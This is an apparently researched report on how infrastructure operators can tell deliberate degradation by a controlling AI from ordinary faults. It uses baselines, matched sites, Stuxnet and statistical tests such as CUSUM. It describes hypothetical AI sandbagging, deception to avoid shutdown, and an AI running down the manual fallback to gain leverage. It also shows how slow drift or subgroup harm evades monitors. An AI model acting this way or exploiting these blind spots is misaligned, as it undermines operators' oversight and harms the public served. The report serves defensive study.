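# Telling Deliberate Degradation from Ordinary Failure in AI-Run Infrastructure

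## What has to be told apart

Running a power grid, water network or cloud computing platform requires many small decisions, such as which line to switch, which pump to rest and which server takes the next load. Ordinary automation has made many of these decisions for decades, and AI systems now prepare or make some of them. When a service gets worse, the people responsible for it have to find out why. The cause will usually be ordinary, such as a worn part, a bug or a temporary spell of bad conditions. But an AI system could also, in principle, perform badly on purpose because it gains something by doing so.

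In this report, "operator" means the people and organisation responsible for an infrastructure service, and "controlling AI" means the AI system that makes or carries out operating decisions for that service. Deliberate degradation is worse performance that a system produces because of what the worse performance achieves. Ordinary failure is worse performance that comes from faults, bugs, drift, chance or honest error rather than from any aim to cause it. An AI's "aim" means only that the effect explains the behaviour, as when a system lets a pump fail because of what happens when pumps fail. The term does not imply that the AI is conscious.

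There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI system deliberately degrading an infrastructure service it was running. The evidence therefore has to come from related cases such as ordinary outages, human sabotage and laboratory tests, each of which is only partly comparable.

### How far AI runs infrastructure in 2026

Much of the AI in utilities only advises. At Duke Energy, a large US electricity company, AI agents (programs that use an AI model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) help prepare the studies required before a new power plant can connect to the grid. Amazon Web Services, which sells the agents, says they cut data preparation from about two weeks of manual work to hours. Engineers make all the final decisions, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*.

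Other systems act on their own outputs. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes one kind that automatically adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial buildings and another that moves electricity use to cheaper hours of the day.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the closest thing to an official account of where AI is used in infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with partner agencies in six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. According to the agencies, predictive models typically run near the machinery, where they spot anomalies or forecast which equipment needs maintenance, and some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that balance loads or hold a known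 safe state. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are typically used in the business offices. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology among the uses that US agencies had reported. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in four countries opened their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by stating that agentic systems increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, though they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Critical infrastructure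 also includes a water company's office computers, so the claim of increasing use is poor evidence that agents are controlling physical equipment such as valves. The US Energy Department is funding research in that direction, and its July 2026 awards include an agentic project for local distribution grids (POWER, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

Regulators do not know the full extent either. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). Connecticut's attorney general said he knows his state's utilities use AI but that the scope is not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

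### A network that gets slightly worse

In a hypothetical utility, an AI handles everything, which goes further than any deployment described above. It carries out 10,000 jobs a day: valve settings, switching orders, inspections and repairs. Normally 1.0% of them fail, or 100 a day. Then the rate rises to 1.1%, and the operator sees about 110 failures a day, none of which looks strange on its own.

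A rise in failures may be due to chance. If failures occur independently and average 100 a day, about one day in six will have 110 or more even when nothing is wrong. If the rise lasts, the equipment may be wearing out. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on systems that join computers to physical machinery, lists valves that stick, motors that lose torque and sensors whose readings slowly drift. A lasting rise may also mean that the AI model has become less accurate. CISA and its partners explain that a model can lose accuracy when it meets data unlike its training data, and that a change in the production process is enough to cause this.

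The cause may also lie outside the network. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, giving AI to more and more of its operators, and past a certain point the whole grid's performance began to decline. Operators with AI had more options to choose from, and those without it struggled to understand their neighbours' actions. By RAND's account, nobody in the simulation wanted the grid to perform worse. The result is simulated, but a real operator in that position would see an unexplained decline that coincided with the arrival of AI, and could easily suspect the wrong cause.

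People with bad intentions can also act through the AI. An attacker can corrupt its training data or insert instructions into the text it reads. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, but only the insider has acted deliberately.

The last candidate is the controlling AI itself. It may have found a shortcut to its target that happens to make ten jobs a day fail, or it may be causing the failures because they are useful to it.

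### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers settled much of the vocabulary for this before modern AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three causally linked terms. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, visible to users or not, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

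Suppose that somebody types the wrong upper limit for a water tank into a settings file. That is the fault, and it lies dormant until the tank gets near the limit. Then the controlling AI treats the tank as full when it is not, which is the error. It shuts the inlet early and a district loses pressure, and there is the failure. Many errors never get that far, since a later reading overwrites them or a second tank makes up the difference. (Bulusu uses "fault" for the deviating signal itself, so the word needs watching when one moves between the two literatures.)

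The operator's dashboard counts failures, but whether degradation was deliberate is a question about faults, which come two steps earlier in the chain. Identifying a fault takes judgement, as the word "adjudged" in the definition implies. Deciding whether an event is a failure can take judgement too. A service can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable, in which case, on the 2004 account, the fault is in the specification. This matters for any AI that works towards a numerical target.

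Avižienis and colleagues sort faults from eight viewpoints, among them whether a fault arises during development or use, in hardware or software, from nature or from people. Eight two-way choices would give 256 combinations, of which they judge 31 likely. Three of the viewpoints bear on purpose:

- Objective. Malicious faults come from someone who means to cause harm, and all others are nonmalicious.
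- Intent. Among nonmalicious faults, a nondeliberate one is a mistake that the person was not aware of making. A deliberate one is a bad decision: the person meant the action, and the action was wrong. Trade-offs to save money or keep up performance often produce these.
- Capability. Some nonmalicious faults are accidents. Others come from people or whole organisations without the competence for the job, and it may take a board of inquiry or a court to say which.

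In this scheme, a fault can therefore be both deliberate and accidental. Suppose an engineer knowingly skips a procedure to keep the water running, without realising the consequences. The resulting fault is deliberate and nonmalicious, and may well also be accidental.

The scheme has no clear category for a controlling AI that degrades a service on its own initiative. It classes malicious faults as human-made, and it treats malicious software as something a person wrote to do harm. If the AI's developers meant well, the fault counts as a nonmalicious development fault. But the AI's conduct in use resembles that of a corrupt insider, whom Avižienis and colleagues list among intruders. Among the challenges that might arrive unexpectedly, they do mention "emergent properties" like those of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

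### Four cases

For an operator the useful division runs by the part that the bad outcome played in producing the behaviour.

1. Accidental fault. A sensor drifts or an update carries a bug, and more jobs fail. Nobody chose anything.
2. Honest misjudgement. The controlling AI makes a decision that would have served the operator well if its forecast had been right. The forecast was wrong.
3. Deliberate action with unintended harm. The controlling AI does what it set out to do, and damage comes along as a by-product.
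4. Degradation as the aim. The controlling AI lets the service get worse because the worse service brings something about.

The maintenance record of a postponed pump overhaul would look the same under any of four explanations. The scheduling software may have dropped the entry. The AI may have expected a mild month and got a heatwave. It may have been given a target that counted hours of pumping, which an overhaul interrupts. Or it may have postponed the overhaul because it stood to gain from the pump breaking down.

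Under the definitions above, only degradation as the aim is deliberate degradation, and everything else on the list is ordinary failure. The hardest line to draw is the one between a harmful by-product and a harmful aim, because both involve a system that acted on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent with orders to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. The missing updates do nothing for the agent. If the machines could install them without restarting, it would have no reason to interfere. Where degradation is the aim, taking away the harm takes away the point of the action. (How an operator might test for this is a matter for the judging of intent.)

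One small real case is hard to classify. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had asked for neither, and the assistant could not undo the removal. The directorate treats this as a shortcut to an assigned task, which seems right as a description of the assistant's goal. But if the user needed the other customer's place, that customer's loss was a means to the goal rather than a by-product, even if the assistant had no ill will.

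### Acts and omissions

A system can make a service worse by acting or by not acting. Avižienis and colleagues class a wrong action as a commission fault and the absence of an action that somebody should have performed as an omission fault. Strategic neglect here means that an AI omits work because of what the resulting decline achieves.

Omissions are harder to find than wrong commands, which are logged with a time and an origin. A failure to order an inspection leaves no entry, so the operator can notice it only by comparing the log with a list of what should have happened. If the controlling AI also writes the maintenance schedule, that list comes from the system under suspicion.

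Neglect is also easy to overlook. The CISA guidance uses the example of a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk in the outline is that equipment "could be replaced prematurely"; it doesn't mention replacing equipment too late. One of the company's measures of success is a 15% cut in maintenance costs, which gives any system that optimises for it an ordinary reason to skimp on maintenance. A second measure, 25% less downtime, discourages this, though perhaps only once the skipped maintenance starts to cause downtime.

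### Why a system might degrade a service

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by an AI on a task it could do better. An AI might sandbag to avoid the consequences of doing well or of being open. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that some AI systems have demonstrated strategic deception, including hiding what they can do, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint.

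Another possible motive is bargaining power. Suppose the service is worth *V* to the operator with the AI in control and *B* with the best alternative, perhaps manual control or an older automatic system. Relying on the AI means accepting terms, such as wider permissions, lighter oversight or a promise not to replace it, that leave the operator worse off by *T*. The operator still does better to accept as long as *V* − *T* is greater than *B*, so the limit on *T* is *V* − *B*. With *V* at 100 and *B* at 80, that limit is 20. If the alternative decays to 60, the limit rises to 40, even though the AI's own service is no better than before.

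A system with this motive would therefore be unwise to degrade its own work, since any drop in *V* reduces its leverage by the same amount. It would instead let the alternative deteriorate. In the example network, ten extra failures a day would bring the overall failure rate to 1.1% wherever they fell, but they would gain the system little leverage if they were scattered over all the jobs and a good deal if they all fell on the upkeep of the manual control room. The system could still use a drop in its own service as a threat, as strikers do, but only if the operator understood the connection, and then the degradation would hardly be covert.

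This hypothesis extends ordinary reasoning about negotiation to AI. It assumes a system that has stable preferences about its own future, keeps track of the operator's alternatives and can affect them. The agencies' reports about deception support at most one part of the hypothesis, that a system can conceal what it does. The operator's alternatives also tend to decay without deliberate degradation. CISA and its partners expect staff who rely heavily on AI to lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. We would therefore expect to find a run-down manual control room under either the bargaining hypothesis or ordinary neglect by people.

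### Two ways to be wrong

An operator can miss sabotage by treating deliberate degradation as ordinary failure, or make a false accusation by treating ordinary failure as deliberate. Avižienis and colleagues describe a similar pair of errors for any detecting mechanism. A false alarm signals a loss that has not occurred, and an unsignaled failure is a loss that goes unreported. The operator also has to judge purpose, and can be right that the failure rate has gone up but wrong about the cause.

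If an operator misses sabotage, the controlling AI keeps its permissions and the damage continues. An operator who wrongly accuses the AI switches off a system that was doing its job and leaves the sensor or valve that caused the trouble in place, where it can also disrupt the replacement.

How often each mistake happens depends heavily on how common sabotage is. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose one decline in 1,000 is deliberate, and a test flags 90% of deliberate declines and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 declines, the test would flag about 50 ordinary ones and, on average, 0.9 deliberate ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Nobody knows the true base rate for AI-run infrastructure, and there is no good way to estimate it yet because there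 are no confirmed cases to count.

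## Recording normal performance before the AI takes over

An operator can tell that a service has got worse only by comparing it with a baseline, which is a record of normal performance, usually from the service's own past. The operator should make this record before the controlling AI takes over, because afterwards the AI's decisions affect almost everything in it.

### What to record, and who keeps it

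Besides the failure rate, the operator needs to record how much of the work due was done, using a list that the AI did not write, to catch omissions. If bargaining power is a possible motive, the operator also needs to record the state of the fallback, such as when staff last ran the network by hand and whether the spare pumps started. Results should be kept separate for each district and type of machine, since damage to a small group barely changes the total. The definition of a failure also has to stay fixed. If the AI can relabel a failed repair as a postponed one, the failure rate will fall without any improvement in the service.

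Many plants can already keep these records in a data historian. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes this as a database that can store sensor readings, the commands that controllers send to machinery and the changes that staff make. Operators choose what it collects and how often, so if they haven't set it to log the backup pumps, they will have no baseline for those pumps later.

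Cary and Cebul advise operators to guard the data historian because attackers could train models on its contents, either to plan an attack or to generate false data that a detection system would accept as normal. A controlling AI could misuse the same data. It needs to read some of the data to do its job, but it doesn't need permission to edit any. It would be sensible to keep an unalterable copy with people who don't run the AI, perhaps an auditor, and to give the AI no access to the readings of a few independent meters.

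A service that depends on the seasons needs at least about one full year of records. Two years are better, because the operator can then use the first to predict the second while the old controller is still in charge. The error in that prediction measures how much the service varies without the AI. If the error is 15%, a 10% rise in failures after handover is weak evidence that the AI changed anything. Some equipment fails too rarely for even two years to be enough, so inspectors can record wear or vibration instead of waiting for breakdowns.

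### Adjusting for load, weather and age

Suppose jobs in the example network fail 0.8% of the time in mild weather and 1.8% in a heatwave. On an average day, 8,000 jobs are in mild districts and 2,000 are in hot ones, which gives 64 + 36 = 100 failures. In a hotter month, the daily split is 7,000 to 3,000, which gives 56 + 54 = 110 failures. The failure rate has risen from 1.0% to 1.1%, but the AI may be doing just as well as the old controller did in each kind of weather.

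The operator should compare the number of failures observed with the number expected under the day's conditions. The operator can calculate the expected number by multiplying the number of jobs done in each condition by the baseline failure rate for that condition, then adding the results. The same calculation works for load and equipment age.

Adjusting for conditions works only if the AI can't influence them. The AI doesn't control the weather or the year a pump was installed, but if it schedules the maintenance, it does control how worn the pump is. Worn pumps fail more often, so an operator who adjusts for wear will conclude that the AI is performing as expected for a network with so many worn pumps. The adjustment hides the harm that the operator was looking for. Similarly, customers determine total demand, but the AI may choose how much of the load each pump carries. It is therefore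 safer to adjust for calendar age and total demand, and to treat wear and the distribution of load as results of the AI's decisions.

### Three designs

The simplest design compares a site's service before and after handover. This controls for permanent features of the site, such as hilly ground or old pipes, but not for anything else that changed at about the same time as the controller. New controllers are often installed with new sensors, for instance, and better sensors detect failures that nobody used to count.

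A second design keeps a similar site under the old controller and subtracts its change from the change at the AI's site. If failures rise from 1.0% to 1.3% at the AI's site and from 1.2% to 1.4% at the other, the estimated effect of the AI is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 percentage points. This removes the effect of anything that hits both sites equally, such as a regional heatwave or a bad batch of parts that both bought. The subtraction is valid only if the two sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The sites must also not affect each other, but on a shared network they may. In RAND's simulated grid, operators without AI struggled because of what their neighbours with AI were doing, so they would have made a poor comparison.

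The third design randomly assigns a share of each day's jobs, say 5% (500 in the example network), to the old controller and the rest to the AI. Both groups then face the same weather, on the same equipment, in the same week. Randomisation balances the groups on average even for causes that nobody has thought of, which neither of the other designs can do. The design also keeps the old controller in use and the people who understand it in practice.

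For random allocation to work, the AI must not be able to predict or influence the draw, and whoever judges whether a job failed should not know which controller handled it. Even then, both groups of jobs rely on the same pipes and pumps, so if the AI neglects a pump, the old controller's jobs fail too and the difference between the groups disappears. An AI could also make itself look good by leaving equipment in a bad state just before the old controller's turn. Random allocation is the best of the three methods for judging separate decisions, such as which crew to send to a leak, but matched sites are better for detecting slow damage to shared equipment. An operator worried about strategic neglect probably needs both.

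### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, took over the industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz plant, which enriches uranium in centrifuges. These are fast-spinning machines linked into groups of 164 called cascades. People carried out the sabotage without AI, but the case is useful because it was hard to tell from normal performance. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) argues that developing Stuxnet required the resources of a state.

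The plant's normal performance was bad. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, who said up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a year. According to Langner, Iran tolerated this because it could build centrifuges faster than they broke. A protection system disconnected any centrifuge that began to vibrate and let the rest of the cascade keep running. The disconnected centrifuges appeared as grey dots on the control room's screens, and Iran was so used to the dots that they are visible in official press photographs from 2008.

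In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and his co-authors at the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think-tank, used the inspectors' counts to work out where the trouble was. The cascades counted below are in the plant's first two modules, A24 and A26, which had 18 each. A cascade "under vacuum" is usually spinning but has no uranium in it.

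| Date | A24 enriching | A26 enriching | A26 under vacuum | A26 disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 18 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

In November 2009 all 36 cascades, containing 5,904 centrifuges, were enriching or under vacuum. At the normal breakage rate of 10% a year, about 150 centrifuges would break in three months. A loss of 1,000 is nearly seven times that, and still more than three times the normal rate if it was spread over six months. The estimate is rough because the inspectors counted cascades, not broken machines. The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, and the analysts inferred how many had broken from the number replaced.

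Anyone watching only the plant's output would have seen an improvement. Albright and colleagues note that production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while A26 was losing most of its working cascades.

A24 serves as a matched site because it had the same type of centrifuge in the same plant. Its performance hardly changed, which counts against a plant-wide cause. A26 could still have had a bad batch, but the analysts thought it would be unusual for the second module to be worse made than the first, and poor manufacture would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. A24's good record also doesn't prove that it escaped attack. It may have used equipment that Stuxnet did not target, or the staff may have replaced broken machines so quickly that the inspectors never saw a gap.

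### False readings and modest damage

The plant's own instruments didn't reveal the attacks, for a different reason in each of the two versions of Stuxnet that Langner analysed. The earlier version, a sample of which was submitted to a virus-scanning site in 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges by closing valves. Before each attack it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them back in a loop to the staff and to any alarm software. The 2009 version changed the speed of the rotors. It raised their speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up. It suspended the normal control program, so the last speed reading stayed in the controller's memory. Because rotor speed is constant in normal operation, the frozen reading looked normal. Langner points out that most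 accounts wrongly say this version also replayed recorded readings.

In both versions, the falsification happened in the controller, before the data reached any screen, so even a perfectly secure historian would have stored the false readings. Operators can send probe signals to expose a replay, but a baseline also needs some measurements that bypass the controller. At Natanz, the simplest of these was listening to the machines. Langner thinks staff in the hall could have heard 164 machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

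The attackers also seem to have limited the damage on purpose. Langner argues that they could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to shorten the machines' lives, because a sudden mass failure would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. Iran also had about 5,000 spares in the summer of 2010, more than the 4,000 or so centrifuges it was running, so wrecking all the running machines at once would have delayed the programme by no more than the two years he credits to Stuxnet. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) similarly suggests that the earlier version, which closed valves in six of a module's 18 cascades, could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious.

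In December 2010, Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the 1,000 broken centrifuges, but they had doubts, including that they could not confirm that the plant used the type of motor controls the software looked for. By February 2011, in an update reported in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), they were referring to "this attack" and its significant effect, and that October the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated the cause as a fact. Two years later, Langner was more careful, writing that nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected, so in theory the problems of 2009 could have had some other cause. Proof that somebody built a tool for sabotage is good evidence of intent, but linking the tool to particular broken machines still depends on the excess of breakages over the baseline.

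### When the baseline already contains the problem

That baseline may not have been clean either. In 2010, Albright and his colleagues relied partly on an interview from mid-2008, before Stuxnet was thought to have reached Iran, as confirmation that the centrifuges broke unusually often without it. The institute's 2013 analysis puts the earlier version at work by late 2007, when Iran was still setting up its first module. Some of the breakage that everyone took for normal could have been sabotage. (Not all of it, probably. Langner suggests that Iran's trouble with this design may go back to 1987.)

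An AI that underperforms from its first day causes the same difficulty. If the operator starts recording at handover, the poor performance becomes the baseline, and the record will show no drop. A record from the old controller's time helps only if the AI does worse than the old controller. Suppose the AI could reduce failures to 0.6% but delivers 1.0%, as the old controller did. Before-and-after comparisons, matched sites and random splits would all fail to detect this, because they compare the AI with the old controller rather than with the AI's own best work. To detect this kind of sandbagging, the operator needs separate evidence of what the AI can do.

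The other problem comes from baselines that update themselves. Many monitoring systems compare today's performance with a recent average so that they can follow ordinary drift. Suppose the baseline is the mean of the previous 30 days, the alarm goes off at 10 failures above it, and the AI lets the daily number of failures rise steadily from 100, by one each month. The mean lags by about half a month, so leaving random variation aside, today's figure is never more than about half a failure above it. After three years the network has about 136 failures a day, and the gap is still about half a failure. With a baseline fixed at 100, the alarm would have gone off after about 300 days.

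A frozen baseline goes out of date as pipes age and towns grow, and comparisons against it will eventually show a decline that is nobody's fault. The operator can keep both a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and a frozen one to catch slow ones. When the frozen baseline needs revising, a person should revise it, record the reason, and keep the old version.

### Ordinary faults that looked deliberate

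Users of AI services have had the opposite experience to Iran's engineers, suspecting a deliberate act where the provider found bugs. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic responded to users' accusations in a status notice in early September, as Willison (2025) observed, and later published a full account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that three infrastructure bugs were the sole cause. This account is Anthropic's own, though it gives a good deal of technical detail.

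The first bug sent some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests from 5 August. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread load across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because a user's later requests were likely to go to the same wrong server. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third made the software exclude the most probable next word.

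Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the drop. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the finished task may miss it. The company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random inconsistency.

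An average can hide a large change in a small group. In the example network, 0.8% of jobs is 80 a day. If the failure rate for those 80 rose from 1.0% to 13.5%, they would account for all ten extra failures. The overall rate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.1%, so the change would be much easier to see on a chart of the affected group alone. Anthropic also had something close to a matched site in Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to the same models. Misrouting there peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two bugs did not occur. Regularly running the same test questions on both platforms and comparing the results could have separated a fault in the servers from a fault in the model.

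It happened again in spring 2026, in Claude Code. Anthropic had made three changes, and it explains that each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first, neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. One change was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once when a user came back to an idle session, but a bug kept clearing it at every turn. Willison (2026) reports that this made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Another change was an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of Claude's code.

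The company made the remaining change knowingly. In March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. If speed was the only reason, the change belongs with deliberate actions whose harm is a by-product. In that case, a user who correctly guessed that the company had turned something down would still have been wrong about the purpose.

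Customers can keep their own records. *Mystery solved* (2026), an unsigned online article and therefore not a strong source, reports that a senior director at the chip maker AMD audited 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and published the result before Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, explained what had happened. A water utility that buys its controlling AI from a vendor is also a customer, so it should keep its own logs. It should also record every change to the settings and software around the model, because in the 2026 case the models themselves had not changed.

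### Wrong answers without an error message

Some ordinary faults look more like tampering than these do. A defective processor can return a wrong result and keep running without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. The third bug of 2025 had a similar effect, but it came from the software that translates programs for Google's AI chips. Anthropic reports that a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug's behaviour also depended on whether debugging tools were switched on, which an investigator could easily mistake for evasion.

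The fault also existed before the decline, masked by a workaround from December 2024. It surfaced in August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. A before-and-after comparison would have correctly dated the decline to the August change, but its "normal" period would have included the faulty code throughout.

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a deliberate version of this, sabotage software with components from 2005 that altered high-precision calculation programs while they ran. The software was built to spread so that computers across a facility would produce equivalent wrong answers. Repeating a calculation on a neighboring machine would expose a single bad processor, because the two results would differ, but it would not expose fast16 or a software bug that both machines share.

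An operator can prepare for all of these by recording a set of calculations with known answers before handover, storing the answers elsewhere, and rerunning the set on every machine at intervals. The checks must run through the same programs as the service, since fast16 altered only the software it targeted. They will show which machines give wrong answers and roughly when the errors began, but not who or what caused them.

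## Calculating how small a drop can be detected

The number of jobs the operator has counted determines whether a small departure from the baseline means anything. Before handover, the operator can calculate how long a drop of a given size would take to detect, and so which drops the monitoring would miss.

The calculation balances two probabilities. The false alarm rate is how often a test signals a change when nothing has changed. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. (The figures for the example network are arithmetic, not measurements.)

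### A test against a known baseline

Suppose the baseline failure rate is p₀ and the operator wants to detect a rise to p₁. If jobs fail independently, the rate observed over n jobs scatters around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The operator draws an alarm line zα standard deviations above p₀, where zα is 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate. For 80% power, the same line must also lie zβ = 0.842 standard deviations below p₁, so that four out of five observed rates land above it once the rise has happened. Setting the two expressions for the line equal and solving for n gives:

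n = ((zα√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + zβ√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

This is the one-sided formula in *Sample sizes required*, a page of the statistics handbook published by NIST, the US standards institute. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, it gives a sample size of about 63,000 jobs, which takes just over six days in the example network. In that time the operator would expect about 632 failures at the old rate and 695 at the new one, and the alarm line is at about 673.

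NIST works through a much easier case, a production line whose defect rate rises from 10% to 20%. Detecting that rise takes only 102 items, even with 90% power. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of jobs needed. The example network would take 614 days to detect one extra failure a day, a rise from 1.00% to 1.01%.

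If the alarm stays silent for six days, the operator can't conclude that nothing has changed, because the test would miss a rate of 1.1% one time in five and a rate of 1.05% about two times in three.

The formula also treats p₀ as known exactly. That is reasonable with a year of records, but not when the operator estimates the comparison rate at the same time, as in the random split between the AI and the old controller. With only 500 jobs a day going to the old controller, a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about 135 days to detect. An even split would take 26 days but would require running half the network on the old controller. Although the random split takes longer, it cancels out the effects of weather shared by both groups.

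### What drift does to the answer

Without a control group, drift in the failure rate can make the test much longer. Suppose the true failure rate of the example network varies independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Chance adds scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Variances add, so the total is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, five times the 0.01 from chance alone. The test therefore takes five times as long, about 31 days. Counting a million jobs a day would shorten it only to 25 days, because each day still supplies just one draw of the drift.

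A factor of five is plausible by the standards of medicine. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares results at 41 hospitals and estimates an overdispersion parameter of 4.39, where 1 would mean chance alone. Several hospitals looked like outliers before the correction for this extra variation, and one remained an outlier on the bad side afterwards. These differences are between hospitals rather than between days, but they show how easily a test that allows only for chance can make results look suspicious.

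Correlation between days makes the wait even longer. If bad days tend to follow bad days, 31 days contain less information than 31 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days that decays geometrically as days get further apart, the drift part of the variance triples over a long average, and the test needs about 80 days. With a correlation of 0.9, which might describe a network that follows the seasons, it needs about 15 months. Some errors don't average out at all. If the operator has misjudged the effect of a dry year, the same error affects every day of that year.

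The easiest remedy is to explain the drift. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* argues that analysts who find excess variation should first look for missing explanatory variables and correct for it statistically only as a last resort. In the example network, a weather adjustment that halved the unexplained drift to 0.1 points would cut the wait from 31 days to about 13.

Simply widening the limits can hide real differences. According to *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, systematic differences may remain among units inside the widened limits, even though all the variation there is usually attributed to chance. If the operator estimated normal drift after handover, erratic decisions by the AI would widen the limits further.

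### Jobs that fail together

Jobs on the same pump or in the same storm also tend to fail together. AI evaluations have the same problem when several questions concern one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was three times as large when it allowed for the grouping. The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so ignoring the grouping would make the test look about nine times more informative than it was.

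In the simplest case, jobs come in groups of m, and any two jobs in a group have correlation ρ. The standard rule is that this multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Daily drift fits this case, with each day as one group of 10,000 jobs. In the example network the correlation is only 0.0004, far too small to notice by comparing jobs, but it still multiplies the variance by five. So the operator has to ask what the jobs share (a day, a pump, a repair crew, a software version) before trusting any sample size.

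### Watching continuously

All of this assumes that the operator knows when to start counting, but the decline may begin at any time. Repeating the six-day test every morning doesn't solve this, because each test is another chance of a false alarm, and the overall false alarm rate rises well above 5%.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, deals with an unknown starting date. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, credit it to Page in 1954. To look for a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, the operator would proceed as follows:

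1. Score each job by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is at 1.1% than at 1.0%. A failure scores ln(1.1), or +0.0953. A success scores ln(0.989/0.990), or −0.00101.
2. Add each score to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would go negative.
3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

The total climbs by about 0.49 a day at the new rate. At the old rate, the scores pull it down by about 0.47 a day, and the reset holds it near zero. Without the reset, a good year would push the total below zero, and a later decline would go unnoticed until the total had climbed back. The arithmetic is also easy to do on paper. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) uses a form from Reynolds and Stoumbos in which the operator adds 1 for each failure and subtracts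 a fixed reference value for each job. Here that value is 0.0105, so each day the total changes by the number of failures minus about 105.

The scores can also allow for known conditions. *Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgeons, describes a version by Steiner and colleagues that uses each patient's expected risk. In the example network, a success in a heatwave, when 1.8% of jobs normally fail, would count more than twice as much in the AI's favour as one in mild weather, when 0.8% do.

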